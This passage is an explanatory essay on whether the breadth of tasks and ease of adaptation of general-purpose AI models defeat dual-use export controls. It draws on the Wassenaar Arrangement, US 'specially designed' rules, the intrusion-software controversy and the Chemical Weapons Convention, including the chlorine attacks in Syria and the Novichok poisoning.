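# Does the generality of AI models change how dual-use controls should be designed?

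## What dual-use controls are and what makes a model general

Dual-use controls are laws and treaties that restrict things with both peaceful and harmful uses. Most of them describe the restricted items, and exporters and customs officers check shipments against the descriptions. For example, a regulator can name the precursor chemicals used to make nerve agents, or specify the material and dimensions of centrifuge parts used to make nuclear weapons. It is much less clear how a regulator should describe an AI model that does thousands of tasks. Most of those tasks are harmless, such as drafting a school essay, but a few are harmful, such as helping someone break into a network.

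The usual meaning of "dual use" is civilian and military. CFG's *Double-edged tech*, a brief from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, takes that meaning from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement that 42 countries recognise. The brief also notes that other rules draw the line elsewhere. A US rule on pathogen research, for instance, counts work as dual use if it might affect public health, crops, animals, the environment or national security. The wider meaning suits AI better, because criminals and terrorists figure in the worry as much as armies do. (Laws on AI itself do not agree on the word: a US executive order applied it to general-purpose models, while the EU's AI Act does without it.)

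A controlled item is one that an official list names or describes in technical terms. Anyone who wants to send it abroad needs a government licence, which officials grant or refuse after looking at the item, the recipient and the stated use. The lists cover software and technical knowledge as well as goods, and governments keep revising them. Britain set out its latest proposed changes in October 2026, in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026).

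Training an AI model produces its weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and whoever holds the weights can run a copy. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell hosted access, which lets customers send requests over the internet and receive answers without holding the model. The seller of a centrifuge part has no such option, because the customer must receive the part to use it.

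Governments have already tried several ways of specifying which AI models a control covers. In January 2025, the United States used training compute, controlling unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. It later rescinded that control. In June 2026, it identified models by name, in an official letter requiring a licence before Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models went to any foreign person. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes both controls.

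China's draft of October 2026 defines some of its controls by task. It would add 23 AI technologies to the country's export catalogue, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). According to the answers China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) gave reporters in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the draft would ban the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code and restrict the export of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. The ministry stressed that most entries carry specific technical indicators. In the trade press, DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) instead describes the targets as "top-ranked" foundation models (another name for general-purpose models) and advanced agents.

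None of these descriptions identifies a model as reliably as a chemical formula identifies a chemical. A count of operations measures the computation used in training, but two models with the same count may differ widely in what they can do. A name does not cover the developer's next product, and a ranking changes with every release. An entry for malicious code is better suited to a tool built to write such code than to a model that can write it along with many other things.

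The Chinese draft also shows why hosted access matters. The ministry's test is whether restricted technology leaves China. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it through an app, a website or an API (an interface through which one program calls another) would not. A lightweight installation on a user's own device would not count either, even though it puts some version of the model abroad.

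### Three meanings of "general"

People who call a model general may mean any of three properties, which tend to occur together in AI but mostly occur separately in older technologies.

Breadth of tasks is the range of tasks a model can do as it stands. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), a paper on foundation models and international security, mentions article writing, programming, legal analysis and help with medical diagnosis. It adds that OpenAI's GPT-4 could navigate a map and draw a picture in typesetting code, though nobody had trained it for either.

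Ease of adaptation is how little work and money it takes to put a model to a new use. Hickey treats this as what separates foundation models from earlier machine learning. A language model that answers customers' questions can be adapted for intelligence analysis, and one that helps doctors with diagnosis can be adapted for battlefield triage. Sometimes a new instruction is enough, but in other cases a developer has to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Hickey says a military user still has to pay for research, testing, matching hardware and compatibility with existing defence systems, among other things.

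A technology's breadth of use across the economy is the number of industries that have adopted it. Economists mean this kind of breadth when they call a technology general-purpose, and their standard examples are the steam engine and the digital computer.

Electricity, computers and chlorine are general only in this last sense, of wide use. Electricity reaches every factory but performs no task until someone builds a motor or a lamp. Chlorine disinfects water, goes into plastics and served as a poison gas in the First World War, but it is one substance with one formula, so a regulator can easily specify it. The computer is harder to classify because it can run any program, but for most of its history a person had to write each program first, and that labour made adaptation expensive. Conversely, a model that a laboratory has trained but not released can perform many tasks and is easy to adapt,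 but nobody in the wider economy uses it yet.

The difference matters because AI models are often compared to electricity in this debate. The comparison is fair for breadth of use, which indicates how much the public would lose from a restriction. It offers little guidance on how to control a single product that can itself carry out a harmful task on request. It is hard to write a list entry for AI models because of their breadth of tasks and ease of adaptation, neither of which electricity has.

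### Distinguishability and integration

States can sometimes control technologies that have both military and civilian uses. They have agreed to limit missiles, warships and nuclear programmes, all of which have civilian counterparts. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) rates 24 military technologies on two scales to explain why some such agreements succeed and others fail.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on the physical features of the military and civilian versions, whether they are developed separately, where and how states deploy them, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. Integration is how deeply a technology is embedded in the armed forces and in the civilian economy. It is high for cheap technologies with many roles and low for expensive ones with one or two.

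When two states agree to limit a weapon, each wants to know whether the other is complying. Satellites and ordinary intelligence are enough if the weapon looks different from civilian products. If it has low distinguishability, meaning that it looks like a civilian product, watching from outside proves little, so the agreement requires more inspection on site.

Integration determines what else inspectors learn. At a nuclear plant, they learn a lot about the nuclear programme but almost nothing about tanks or aircraft, which helps explain why states have let them in. At a factory for civilian drones, they would see how the country could produce military drones in a war, and perhaps learn trade secrets about power systems. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration the "dead zone" for arms control, because any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating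 also reveals more than the host can accept.

| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles in silos (1970s) | High | Low | US–Soviet limits without on-site inspection |
| Production of nuclear material | Low | Low | Non-Proliferation Treaty, with intrusive inspection |
| Warships | High | High | Naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, checked by national intelligence |
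| Biotechnology (since 1953) | Low | High | A ban with major verification problems |
| General-purpose models | Low | High | Vaynman and Volpe expect arms control to fail |

A technology's place on the scales can change, as it did for Soviet rockets. In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. When the two governments discussed a missile freeze in 1964, the United States asked to inspect both missile and space launch sites, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open pads. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments then agreed to limits on missiles.

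For space technology, by contrast, three rounds of anti-satellite talks, begun in 1978, produced no agreement. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators kept asking to add the American Space Shuttle to the list of banned weapons. The Americans refused but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify that the shuttle was harmless. By then satellites also served conventional forces and commercial customers, so inspection would have exposed far more than the weapons in question.

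Biotechnology is in the same position. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives the example of a fermenter, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents in a building full of commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspectorate, though Daley notes that this is partly due to politics, including disputes over export controls and defensive research.

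Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone too. They expect military and civilian systems to look alike from outside, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code, and they expect the technology to spread through both armies and economies. Hickey applies the same scales to foundation models and reaches a similar rating, but adds that distinguishability varies over a model's life. The computing power used for training offers the best chance of telling uses apart, though doing so is still hard. Daley likewise places training clusters, the large installations of chips on which developers build models, somewhere between silos and fermenters. Outsiders can find a cluster because it draws power and needs cooling, but the same machines may serve a commercial product one week and an intelligence agency the next.

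The placement of AI deserves some caution. Vaynman and Volpe tested their idea on weapons and weapon platforms, and deliberately left out technologies that merely enable others, such as electricity. They thought most enabling technologies would have fallen in the dead zone, but also that states had little to gain from limiting them. AI, as they describe it, is an enabling technology, so its rating extends a pattern from missiles and drones to a different kind of technology.

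They returned to the subject in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. They argue that AI is hard to control because its military and civilian uses are so alike and so entangled, and that being "general-purpose" does not in itself explain the difficulty. They also think governments could deliberately separate the two uses, for example by requiring military AI to run on distinct hardware, much as the superpowers unintentionally did when they moved their missiles underground.

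The framework concerns rival states that inspect one another. Disclosure is less risky in licensing, because a government can demand test results from a company under its own jurisdiction without handing secrets to an adversary. Low distinguishability is still a problem, since a licensing officer cannot tell from a file of weights whether the buyer will use it for customer service or for hacking.

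### Three answers and four disputed points

Writers on AI policy draw three different conclusions from generality. Some think a tool with so many ordinary uses is a poor target for controls, so the law should restrict harmful uses rather than the model itself. Others think that calling every large model dual-use dilutes the controls. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that these controls restrict the models that need the most computing power but leave task-specific targeting and cyber tools available on less restricted hardware. Still others think generality increases the danger. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) points out that AI can spread as widely as the railways did but, unlike them, has great destructive potential.

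A person could hold both of the last two views, believing that general-purpose models are dangerous and that current definitions cover the wrong ones. The choice among the three views depends largely on four points that evidence could help settle.

Relative danger concerns whether general-purpose models add more to someone's ability to build a weapon than specialised tools such as molecule-design software. If the specialised tools add more, a control on large models misses the main source of risk. Separability concerns whether a developer can remove or lock away a dangerous ability and keep the rest. If the developer can't, a regulator has no way to restrict that ability without also restricting ordinary uses such as writing essays and fixing software.

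What counts as a transfer is partly a legal question. Export law developed around things that cross a border, but a foreign customer with hosted access receives a model's answers while its weights stay in the country where they are hosted. People also disagree about whether buyers who are refused a model will find a substitute. A licence requirement in one country achieves little if they can download an open-weight model of similar ability or use a supplier elsewhere. Any control can delay them only until such a substitute appears.

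## How export lists control narrow items, and where a general model falls outside them

To find out whether a product needs a licence, an exporter classifies it by comparing it with the entries on a control list. Some entries are very exact. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs dual-use export controls, gives the example of a valve, which the US list controls if it has a nominal size of at least 5 millimetres, has a bellows seal, and is made entirely of, or lined with, aluminium, nickel or certain alloys. An engineer can check this from a drawing and a materials certificate without knowing anything about the customer.

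Export control lists in different countries resemble one another because members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on common entries. The arrangement cannot bind its members (Hinck, 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*), so each government writes the entries into its own law. The United States uses the Export Administration Regulations, and the European Union uses Regulation 2021/821, whose first annex contains the list. In September 2025 the European Commission added items in quantum technology and semiconductor manufacturing to the EU list, but the legal news service Mondaq notes that lists based on Wassenaar generally do not name AI as an item.

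### The four tests

Classifying software or knowledge takes more steps than classifying a valve. An exporter has to ask:

1. Does the list describe the item by its technical parameters?
2. If the item is software, did someone "specially design or modify" it for a listed item?
3. If the item is technology, meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a product, is it "required" for a listed item to reach the controlled performance?
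4. If none of these applies, does a catch-all control require a licence anyway, because of the end use or the end user?

In a 2026 analysis published by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Kolja Brockmann examines how these tests apply to AI algorithms, training data and models. Brockmann finds that a model might count as software or as technology. Wassenaar's examples of technical data include models, formulae and tables, which could cover a file of weights. An exporter may therefore have to apply both tests to the same file. Governments also differ in how strictly they read "specially designed or modified", so two of them could reach different answers about the same model.

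The US definition of "specially designed" has two stages, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) call "catch" and "release". The definition catches an item if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function that the list entry describes. It also catches software for use in or with a listed product. Several releases then exclude ordinary products. One covers software developed for both listed and unlisted products, and another covers general-purpose software, developed with no particular product or type of product in mind. To rely on either, a company needs documents from the time of development, such as design papers, marketing plans or contracts.

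The Bureau illustrates "peculiarly responsible" with a garage door opener. The US list controls devices specially designed to set off explosives electrically. A garage door opener sends a coded signal that makes another machine act, and someone could wire one to a charge. But its range is short and its coding is simpler than a detonator usually needs, so it lacks the properties the entry covers. A transmitter with a longer range, interference-proof coding and signals specific to blasting caps would have them. The test therefore depends on the properties developers gave the product, and the possibility of misuse is not enough to meet it.

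For technology, the equivalent word is "required". The US rule, copied in the University of Washington's *General Technology Note*, controls technology required for the development, production or use of listed items. Information about a listed machine tool is controlled only if it helps the tool reach the performance that put it on the list. SIPRI concludes that most basic machine-learning algorithms would not count as "required", even where the list covers the finished model, because they have so many applications.

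SIPRI suggests that exporters look for signs of purpose at each stage of building an AI system. A learning algorithm shows very little. Training data shows more once somebody has selected, structured and labelled it, because the labels reflect what the finished model should do. Many arms manufacturers prepare their own data or commission a proprietary set, which makes their models easier to classify. For instance, if a model is trained on labelled radar returns for a missile seeker, the data clearly indicates its purpose. An off-the-shelf model built for a wide variety of uses may end up in the same missile, but it gives an exporter far less evidence of its purpose.

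Catch-all controls cover unlisted items. According to SIPRI, the multilateral standards apply these controls when software or technology is destined for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, or for a military end use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. Article 4 of the EU regulation follows the same pattern, and Article 5 adds unlisted cyber-surveillance items that may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. The United States also names foreign companies and organisations, and exporters need a licence to send them even ordinary goods.

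### A specialised tool for satellite images

In January 2020 the United States wrote a list entry for one narrow AI task. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) covered software for training a deep convolutional neural network, a kind of network widely used on pictures, to analyse geospatial imagery and point clouds (sets of coordinates that map a surface). To fall under the entry, the software had to be specially designed for that purpose and do all of the following:

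- give the user a graphical interface for marking objects, such as vehicles or houses, so as to extract examples of what the network should and should not look for;
- reduce variation between the positive examples by normalising their scale, colour and rotation;
- train the network on the positive and negative examples;
- use the trained network to find objects by matching their rotational pattern with the pattern in the examples.

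A company could check its product against this description almost as easily as a valve maker could. If the product had all four features, the company needed a licence to send it anywhere except Canada, and officials would consider each application individually. The only exception covered certain exports by or to the US government. Because the description was so precise, a rival product that left out the colour normalisation would have fallen outside the entry, even if it found vehicles just as well.

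The Bureau put the software in a temporary class for items it wants to control before they have a permanent entry. An item stays there for one year. The Bureau can add two years if the US government has asked a body such as Wassenaar to adopt the control internationally. Extending the control beyond three years requires a senior official to determine that the extension serves national security or foreign policy, and the Bureau must publish that determination.

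The United States took its proposal to Wassenaar, but the pandemic delayed its consideration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) explains that the members did not formally meet in 2020 and had too little time for the proposal in 2021. The Bureau therefore extended the control twice, the second time until January 6, 2023.

The geospatial control probably lapsed after three years, although its entry still appears in the regulations. In a copy checked in June 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* gives January 6, 2023 as the date on which the software drops to the residual class, EAR99, unless the Bureau reclassifies it or renews the control. The table's amendment history ends in January 2022. The table also still lists an epoxy with an expiry date in 2016, so an item's presence there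 does not show that its control is in force. EAR99 items remain under US jurisdiction but need no licence for most exports, and catch-all controls still apply to them.

### The same task with a general-purpose model

Suppose a company wants to export the weights of a general-purpose model that accepts text and pictures, and that the geospatial entry is still in force. A user can give the model a satellite photograph and ask it to mark every vehicle.

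The model falls outside the entry because it finds objects in images by a different method from the one the entry describes. It has an interface, but it does not ask the user for positive and negative examples, normalise them or train a new network on them. It finds the vehicles using what it learned in its original training. Most current general-purpose models also use a different type of network, called a transformer.

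A regulator could fix that part by rewriting the entry around the result, so that it covered any software "specially designed" to find vehicles in satellite images. The general-purpose model would then fall outside the entry, because its developer trained it for thousands of tasks and image analysis was only one of them. If a licensing officer argued that training had nevertheless given the model the relevant properties, the developer could invoke the release for general-purpose software and submit its design papers and marketing plans as evidence.

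The garage door opener falls outside the controls partly because it would make a poor detonator. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot rely on poor performance, because the model may be as good at finding vehicles as the specialised tool, or better. The model falls outside the controls because of its developer's purpose. According to the Bureau's guidance, neither the first use of a product nor its largest market matters for this release. A model could therefore qualify even if its first big customer was an air force, provided that the developer had not built it for a particular kind of military equipment.

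Treating the weights as technology gives much the same result. They would have to be required for a listed item, such as a drone's guidance system, to reach its controlled performance. An engineer might use the model while designing that system, as they might use a textbook or a calculator, but the system's performance does not depend on the model.

Only the catch-all test remains, and its result depends on the buyer. The company needs no licence to sell the weights to a mapping firm in a friendly country, but it probably needs one to sell the same weights to the air force of a country under a UN arms embargo.

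Adapting a model can bring it back onto the list. If a contractor fine-tunes the model on labelled images so that it can guide a listed drone, the new version looks much more like software specially designed for that drone. The US definition of technology similarly treats a modified design as a new item. But fine-tuning costs far less than the original training, and the recipient can do it after the export. The licensing officer would then have examined the model before it had the one feature that matters under the law.

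If a user asked for a program with all four features in the 2020 entry, a capable model might well produce one. Exporting that program would have needed a licence, but the entry would not have covered the model that wrote it.

These gaps arise because the lists' tests, which are meant to leave ordinary commerce alone, depend on what a product's developer intended. SIPRI accepts that export controls cannot cover every transfer of widely applicable models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade. The United States tried to control general-purpose models by other means, first through the 2025 rule on model weights and then through licence letters to a particular company.

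### The list entry that caught security researchers

Governments had a bad experience with broader wording in export controls on software. During the Arab Spring, it emerged that repressive governments were using Western surveillance products against dissidents. In response, Hinck writes, Britain and France negotiated new Wassenaar entries in 2013, including one on "intrusion software".

To meet the definition, software had to avoid detection by monitoring tools or defeat protective measures. It also had to extract data from a device or change the normal running of a program so that the program carried out instructions from outside. Wassenaar's members controlled the systems and programs that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with such software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. They had in mind the toolkits that companies sell to police forces and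 intelligence agencies.

Security companies use many of the same techniques for defence. Penetration testers attack a client's network, with permission, to find its weaknesses. Makers of protective software told officials that their products also hook into a system and modify its code. A definition based on what code does therefore could not separate the two groups.

The United States published its version of the controls in May 2015. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) said they would cover penetration-testing products and proprietary research on vulnerabilities, the flaws through which attackers get in. Exporters would need a licence for every destination but Canada, with almost no exceptions. Officials could ask to see source code. By default, they would refuse a licence for any product that had or supported a rootkit, which hides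 an intruder's presence, or an exploit for a flaw still unknown to the software's maker.

The proposal drew almost 300 comments. Sergey Bratus, a security researcher at Dartmouth College, wrote that it would directly affect his research, called its language overbroad and vague, and predicted that it would damage American cyber-defence companies (Bratus, 2015). Other commenters worried about delay. Learn Export Compliance, a trade-compliance publication, describes a scenario they raised, in which researchers who find a flaw in a foreign company's product have to wait for a licence before telling the company.

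The US rules on deemed exports made matters worse, because they count releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export. SC Magazine reported that researchers at an American company might therefore need a licence to discuss a threat with a colleague in the same office who was not a US citizen. It also quoted Cheri McGuire of Symantec, a security company, who objected that "Security does not differentiate intent of use."

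Some critics objected to the scope of the American proposal but did not want to abandon the controls. In joint comments published by the digital-rights group EFF (2015), civil-society organisations supported the aim of keeping surveillance tools from repressive governments. They asked for an existing licence exception to cover cybersecurity software, and for broad authorisations for penetration-testing tools that did not qualify for the exception.

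The Bureau withdrew the proposal, but the wording underneath it belonged to Wassenaar, so the United States had to persuade the other members to change it. In March 2016 the Commerce Secretary told industry groups that the government had proposed eliminating some of the controls altogether, according to the law firm Steptoe. The attempt failed that December. A year later the members agreed to narrower terms:

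- For programs that merely operated or communicated with intrusion software, the entry now speaks of "command and control", which fits an attacker's tools better.
- It leaves out products limited to basic software updates.
- The control on technology no longer applies to vulnerability disclosure or to responding to a cyber incident.

The United States adopted these terms in an interim rule in October 2021 and a final rule in May 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. The interim rule also created a licence exception, called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, that lets companies send the listed tools to most countries without applying for a licence (Federal Register, *Information Security Controls*, 2021). The exception does not cover embargoed destinations or government users in many countries of concern to the United States.

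Private users in some of those countries, including China, also face restrictions, except for vulnerability disclosure and incident response. For deemed exports, only the restriction on government users applies, which removes much of the problem for colleagues who share an office. No one can use the exception if the exporter knows or has reason to know that the tool will be used on a system without its owner's permission.

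The final rule thus combines a narrower list with conditions on who will use the tool and for what. One company warned that researchers would have to check whether a person worked for a government before talking to them. The Bureau agreed in its reply (Federal Register, 2022) that this would sometimes be necessary, but kept the requirement because people acting for a government might otherwise obtain tools that the government itself could not.

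The Bureau expected the burden to be small. In 2020, exporters made 980 shipments, worth about $39 million, under the existing list entries that the rule affected. Of those, 120 went to destinations where the new exception would not be available, and the Bureau expected such shipments to need a licence application. It had no export records for the newly created entries, so it estimated those exports from wider trade statistics.

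The final rule also closed a loophole that would have let a company add encryption to a hacking tool and export it under a different exception. The Bureau attached the same condition about unauthorised use to that exception. Even when a list is fairly specific, an extra function can move a product from one category to another.

A general-purpose model that can find flaws and write exploits does some of what the controlled tools do, but it likely falls outside the intrusion software entry because its developer did not specially design it to generate or command such software. It falls outside the geospatial entry for the same reason. A model fine-tuned to write exploits would be a much closer case.

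The 2015 proposal also shows that an entry drafted around abilities can cover too many people. The industry it addressed was fairly small, yet it covered the people who protect networks as well as those who attack them. An entry for any model able to write an exploit would also cover programmers, teachers and office workers. The renegotiation shows that governments can fix a bad entry when specialists tell them what it would cover, but the fix took years, and developers now release new models every few months.

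### Knowing the customer and seeing the transfer

Whether an unlisted model needs an export licence depends largely on what the exporter knows, because such models are covered mainly by catch-all controls. While a list entry applies to a valve whoever buys it, a catch-all control usually begins to apply when the exporter learns, or an official tells the exporter, that the buyer intends a prohibited use. Under the EU regulation, an exporter who is aware of such a use must notify the national authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

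Sellers cannot avoid controls that depend on their knowledge simply by asking no questions. US rules count awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, and officials can infer that awareness from a seller's deliberate avoidance of the facts. During the cyber rulemaking, companies asked the Bureau when they would have "reason to know" that a customer planned unauthorised surveillance. The Bureau replied that the phrase means the same as knowledge elsewhere in the regulations. It pointed them to its general "Know Your Customer" guidance and declined to write guidance specific to the cyber sector.

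Such checks suit a company that sells a few expensive machines. It can visit the buyer's factory, ask for a statement of the intended use and notice if the order makes no sense for the buyer's business. The checks work much less well for general-purpose models. Almost any organisation has a plausible reason to want one, so an order from a front company does not stand out. A customer may also start with harmless work and move to harmful work a year later. A provider of hosted access can at least look at how customers use the model, but a company that hands over the weights cannot.

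Governments have trouble detecting AI exports. Customs officers can inspect a machine tool at a port, but SIPRI points out that transfers of algorithms, training data and models are almost always intangible. They happen when someone sends a file or gives a colleague access to a server. Authorities therefore have to rely on investigations and specialised audits, including digital forensics, to detect and prove violations. Compliance also depends heavily on how companies control who can open which files. Some companies and researchers may not even realise that they are exporters.

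Catch-all controls are hard to evaluate in practice. SIPRI gives no figures for how often governments use them, and a count of licence applications would miss sales that companies refused out of caution or completed unaware of a problem. The case for relying on these controls for AI rests more on how much they legally cover than on evidence that they work.

SIPRI also says governments have not agreed which conventional military uses of AI are dangerous enough to deserve special restrictions. They still disagree about autonomy in weapons and about software that helps select targets, such as Israel's Lavender system. Treaties and export-control groups set out when officials should refuse a licence for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but the Arms Trade Treaty and humanitarian law offer only general standards for conventional military uses. An exporter who knows exactly what a customer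 intends may therefore still not know whether the law allows it.

SIPRI suggests that governments could state which end uses of AI should trigger controls, possibly including integration into fully autonomous weapons. They could also publish guidance on when a model or a set of training data counts as "required" or "specially designed or modified". Both steps would help a company that already suspects it needs a licence, but better guidance would not change whether controls apply to a model that its developer plainly built for general use.

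Wassenaar or the EU could also list particular sensitive AI technologies, such as facial recognition, with parameters that make training data and models easier to classify. This would work best for specialised systems. If a facial-recognition entry covered only software built to match faces, it would have the same gap as the geospatial entry, because it would leave out a general-purpose model that can match faces on request.

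SIPRI's remaining proposal is to extend military end-use controls to more high-risk destinations and users, including those likely to use AI in grave violations of human rights. Of the four proposals, this would do most to bring general-purpose models under control, because it does not depend on how the models were designed. Exporters would have more work to do, since they would have to find out how a larger group of customers intends to use a product that has so many uses.

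## How the Chemical Weapons Convention handles chemicals with many peaceful uses

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, governments apply a purpose test to every toxic chemical, including many that factories make in enormous amounts for peaceful use. Like export officials, they have to ask what people will do with an ordinary product. All but four states have joined the convention, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that they comply.

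The Convention's ban covers all toxic chemicals and depends on the purpose they are intended for, but its inspections are based mostly on lists, called schedules, that cover far fewer chemicals.

### A ban that depends on purpose

In the OPCW's text of Article II, toxic chemicals and their precursors are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception holds only as long as their types and quantities fit those purposes. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. (The phrase has nothing to do with general-purpose AI models.)

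The terms are very wide. A toxic chemical is any chemical whose action on living processes can kill people or animals, harm them permanently or incapacitate them for a time. A precursor is any reactant that takes part at any stage in producing one, by any method. The permitted purposes are also wide:

- industry, agriculture, research, medicine and other peaceful purposes;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
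- military purposes that do not use toxicity as a method of warfare;
- law enforcement, including riot control.

The test of types and quantities matters because a government can easily lie about its intentions. A government might hold half a tonne of nerve agent and say it is for testing gas masks. Protection is a permitted purpose, but testing masks takes far less than half a tonne, so the stock would be a chemical weapon whatever the government said. A waterworks with many tonnes of chlorine passes the same test because it needs that chemical in that amount.

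Article II applies a design test to munitions, much like the tests in export lists. A device counts as a chemical weapon if someone "specifically designed" it to cause harm by releasing toxic chemicals. But the Convention covers the chemical separately from the device. An ordinary gas cylinder may fail the design test, but the gas inside it is still a chemical weapon if its owner intends to poison people with it. A general-purpose product can escape an export list because of what its maker intended, but the maker's intention alone doesn't exempt a chemical from the Convention.

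The ban also applies earlier than a catch-all export control. States may not develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, even if nothing crosses a border.

### What governments declare and inspectors check

Inspectors could not possibly investigate the purpose of every toxic chemical in the world. Governments therefore declare certain activities each year, and the OPCW visits a selection of the sites. The three schedules rank chemicals by their danger and their commercial use, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). The thresholds and notice periods below come from a guide for British companies, the UKNA's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016). (UKNA is the UK National Authority, the office that handles the inspections in Britain.)

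| Category | Chemicals covered | Yearly amount that makes a site open to inspection | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons agents with little or no peaceful use | Any declared production facility | 24 hours | No limit |
| Schedule 2 | Weapons precursors and toxic chemicals with some legitimate uses | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours |
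| Schedule 3 | Similar chemicals made in large commercial quantities | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | Most other carbon compounds | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

The category of unscheduled chemicals comes closest to the problem of general-purpose AI. Inspectors visit plants that make these chemicals mainly because of the equipment, more than the chemicals themselves. Versatile equipment that makes pesticides or drug ingredients might also be able to make a weapons agent. The rule in effect controls capability, using tonnage as a rough proxy.

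The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires governments to list any site that made more than 200 tonnes of these chemicals in the previous year. They must also list any site with a plant that made more than 30 tonnes of a single such chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements common in chemical weapons. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt. The OPCW then selects sites for inspection at random, weighted by geography and by what it knows about each plant. Its inspectors look above all for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals and may take samples.

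The rules also protect the companies. Inspectors can make no more than two routine visits a year to a site of this kind, and the host government can limit what they see inside the plant. Each country has a combined cap for Schedule 3 sites and these plants, equal to three inspections plus 5 per cent of the number of declared sites, or 20 inspections if that is lower.

In Britain, for example, 66 organisations declared production of unscheduled organic chemicals in 2025, and none declared Schedule 3 production, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). If each had one site, the cap would allow six visits a year. Inspectors made three visits and took samples during one. Since 1997 they have made 93 visits to plants producing unscheduled organic chemicals, more than to all the sites for scheduled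 chemicals combined.

By the end of August 2025, the OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries. It had also verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons that governments had declared. If a member suspects another of hiding something, it can demand a challenge inspection at any site, declared or not, though no member has ever done so. The accused state cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection.

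### Chlorine in Syria

Under this system, companies do not have to declare chlorine production, however much they make. Chlorine is on none of the schedules, and the category of unscheduled organic chemicals does not cover it because it is an element rather than a carbon compound. Inspectors would probably learn little from such declarations, since so many waterworks and plastics factories have good reason to hold chlorine.

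The Convention's purpose test covers chlorine. Syria joined the Convention in October 2013, after which an international operation removed and destroyed more than 1,300 tonnes of declared chemical agents. The OPCW confirmed in January 2016 that the declared weapons had been destroyed. On the evening of October 1 that year, a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one yellow gas cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita, close to a hospital. The cylinder burst and released chlorine, injuring 35 people whom investigators identified by name and affecting dozens more.

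OPCW investigators published that account in January 2026, having found "reasonable grounds" to believe it. They reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements. They also had laboratories examine the corrosion inside the cylinder, its paint and the remains of its brass valve to establish what it had held. In a correction in March 2026, the OPCW added that industrial gas cylinders have many uses, so the markings on this one do not indicate where it came from or what it contained.

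Kafr Zeita was one of several such attacks. The same team had already blamed Syrian forces for dropping chlorine in the Hama region in 2017 and on the town of Saraqib in 2018, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syrian Air Force May Have Dropped Chlorine Bomb On Town* reported. It had also blamed them for a deadly attack on Douma in 2018.

The purpose test worked well as a legal definition. People could call these attacks violations without first adding chlorine to a list, and the water industry went on using it. But the test worked badly as a means of prevention. Inspectors had no routine reason to track Syria's chlorine, and the finding on Kafr Zeita came more than nine years after the attack. The investigators got full access to the country only after the Assad government fell in December 2024. They also have no power to rule that a state has broken the Convention, because its members decide that.

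The OPCW was also never able to verify that Syria's declaration was complete, and says the former government continually tried to mislead it. In March 2026 a UN official told the Security Council that at least two more Syrian sites might need to be declared, but that conflict in the region had put further visits on hold (Rev, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26*, 2026). Routine inspections start from what a government declares, and no other member used a challenge inspection to look further.

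### Adding the Novichok agents

In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had developed. None of the Convention's schedules listed it, but it was still a chemical weapon because it was toxic and the people who held it meant to kill with it.

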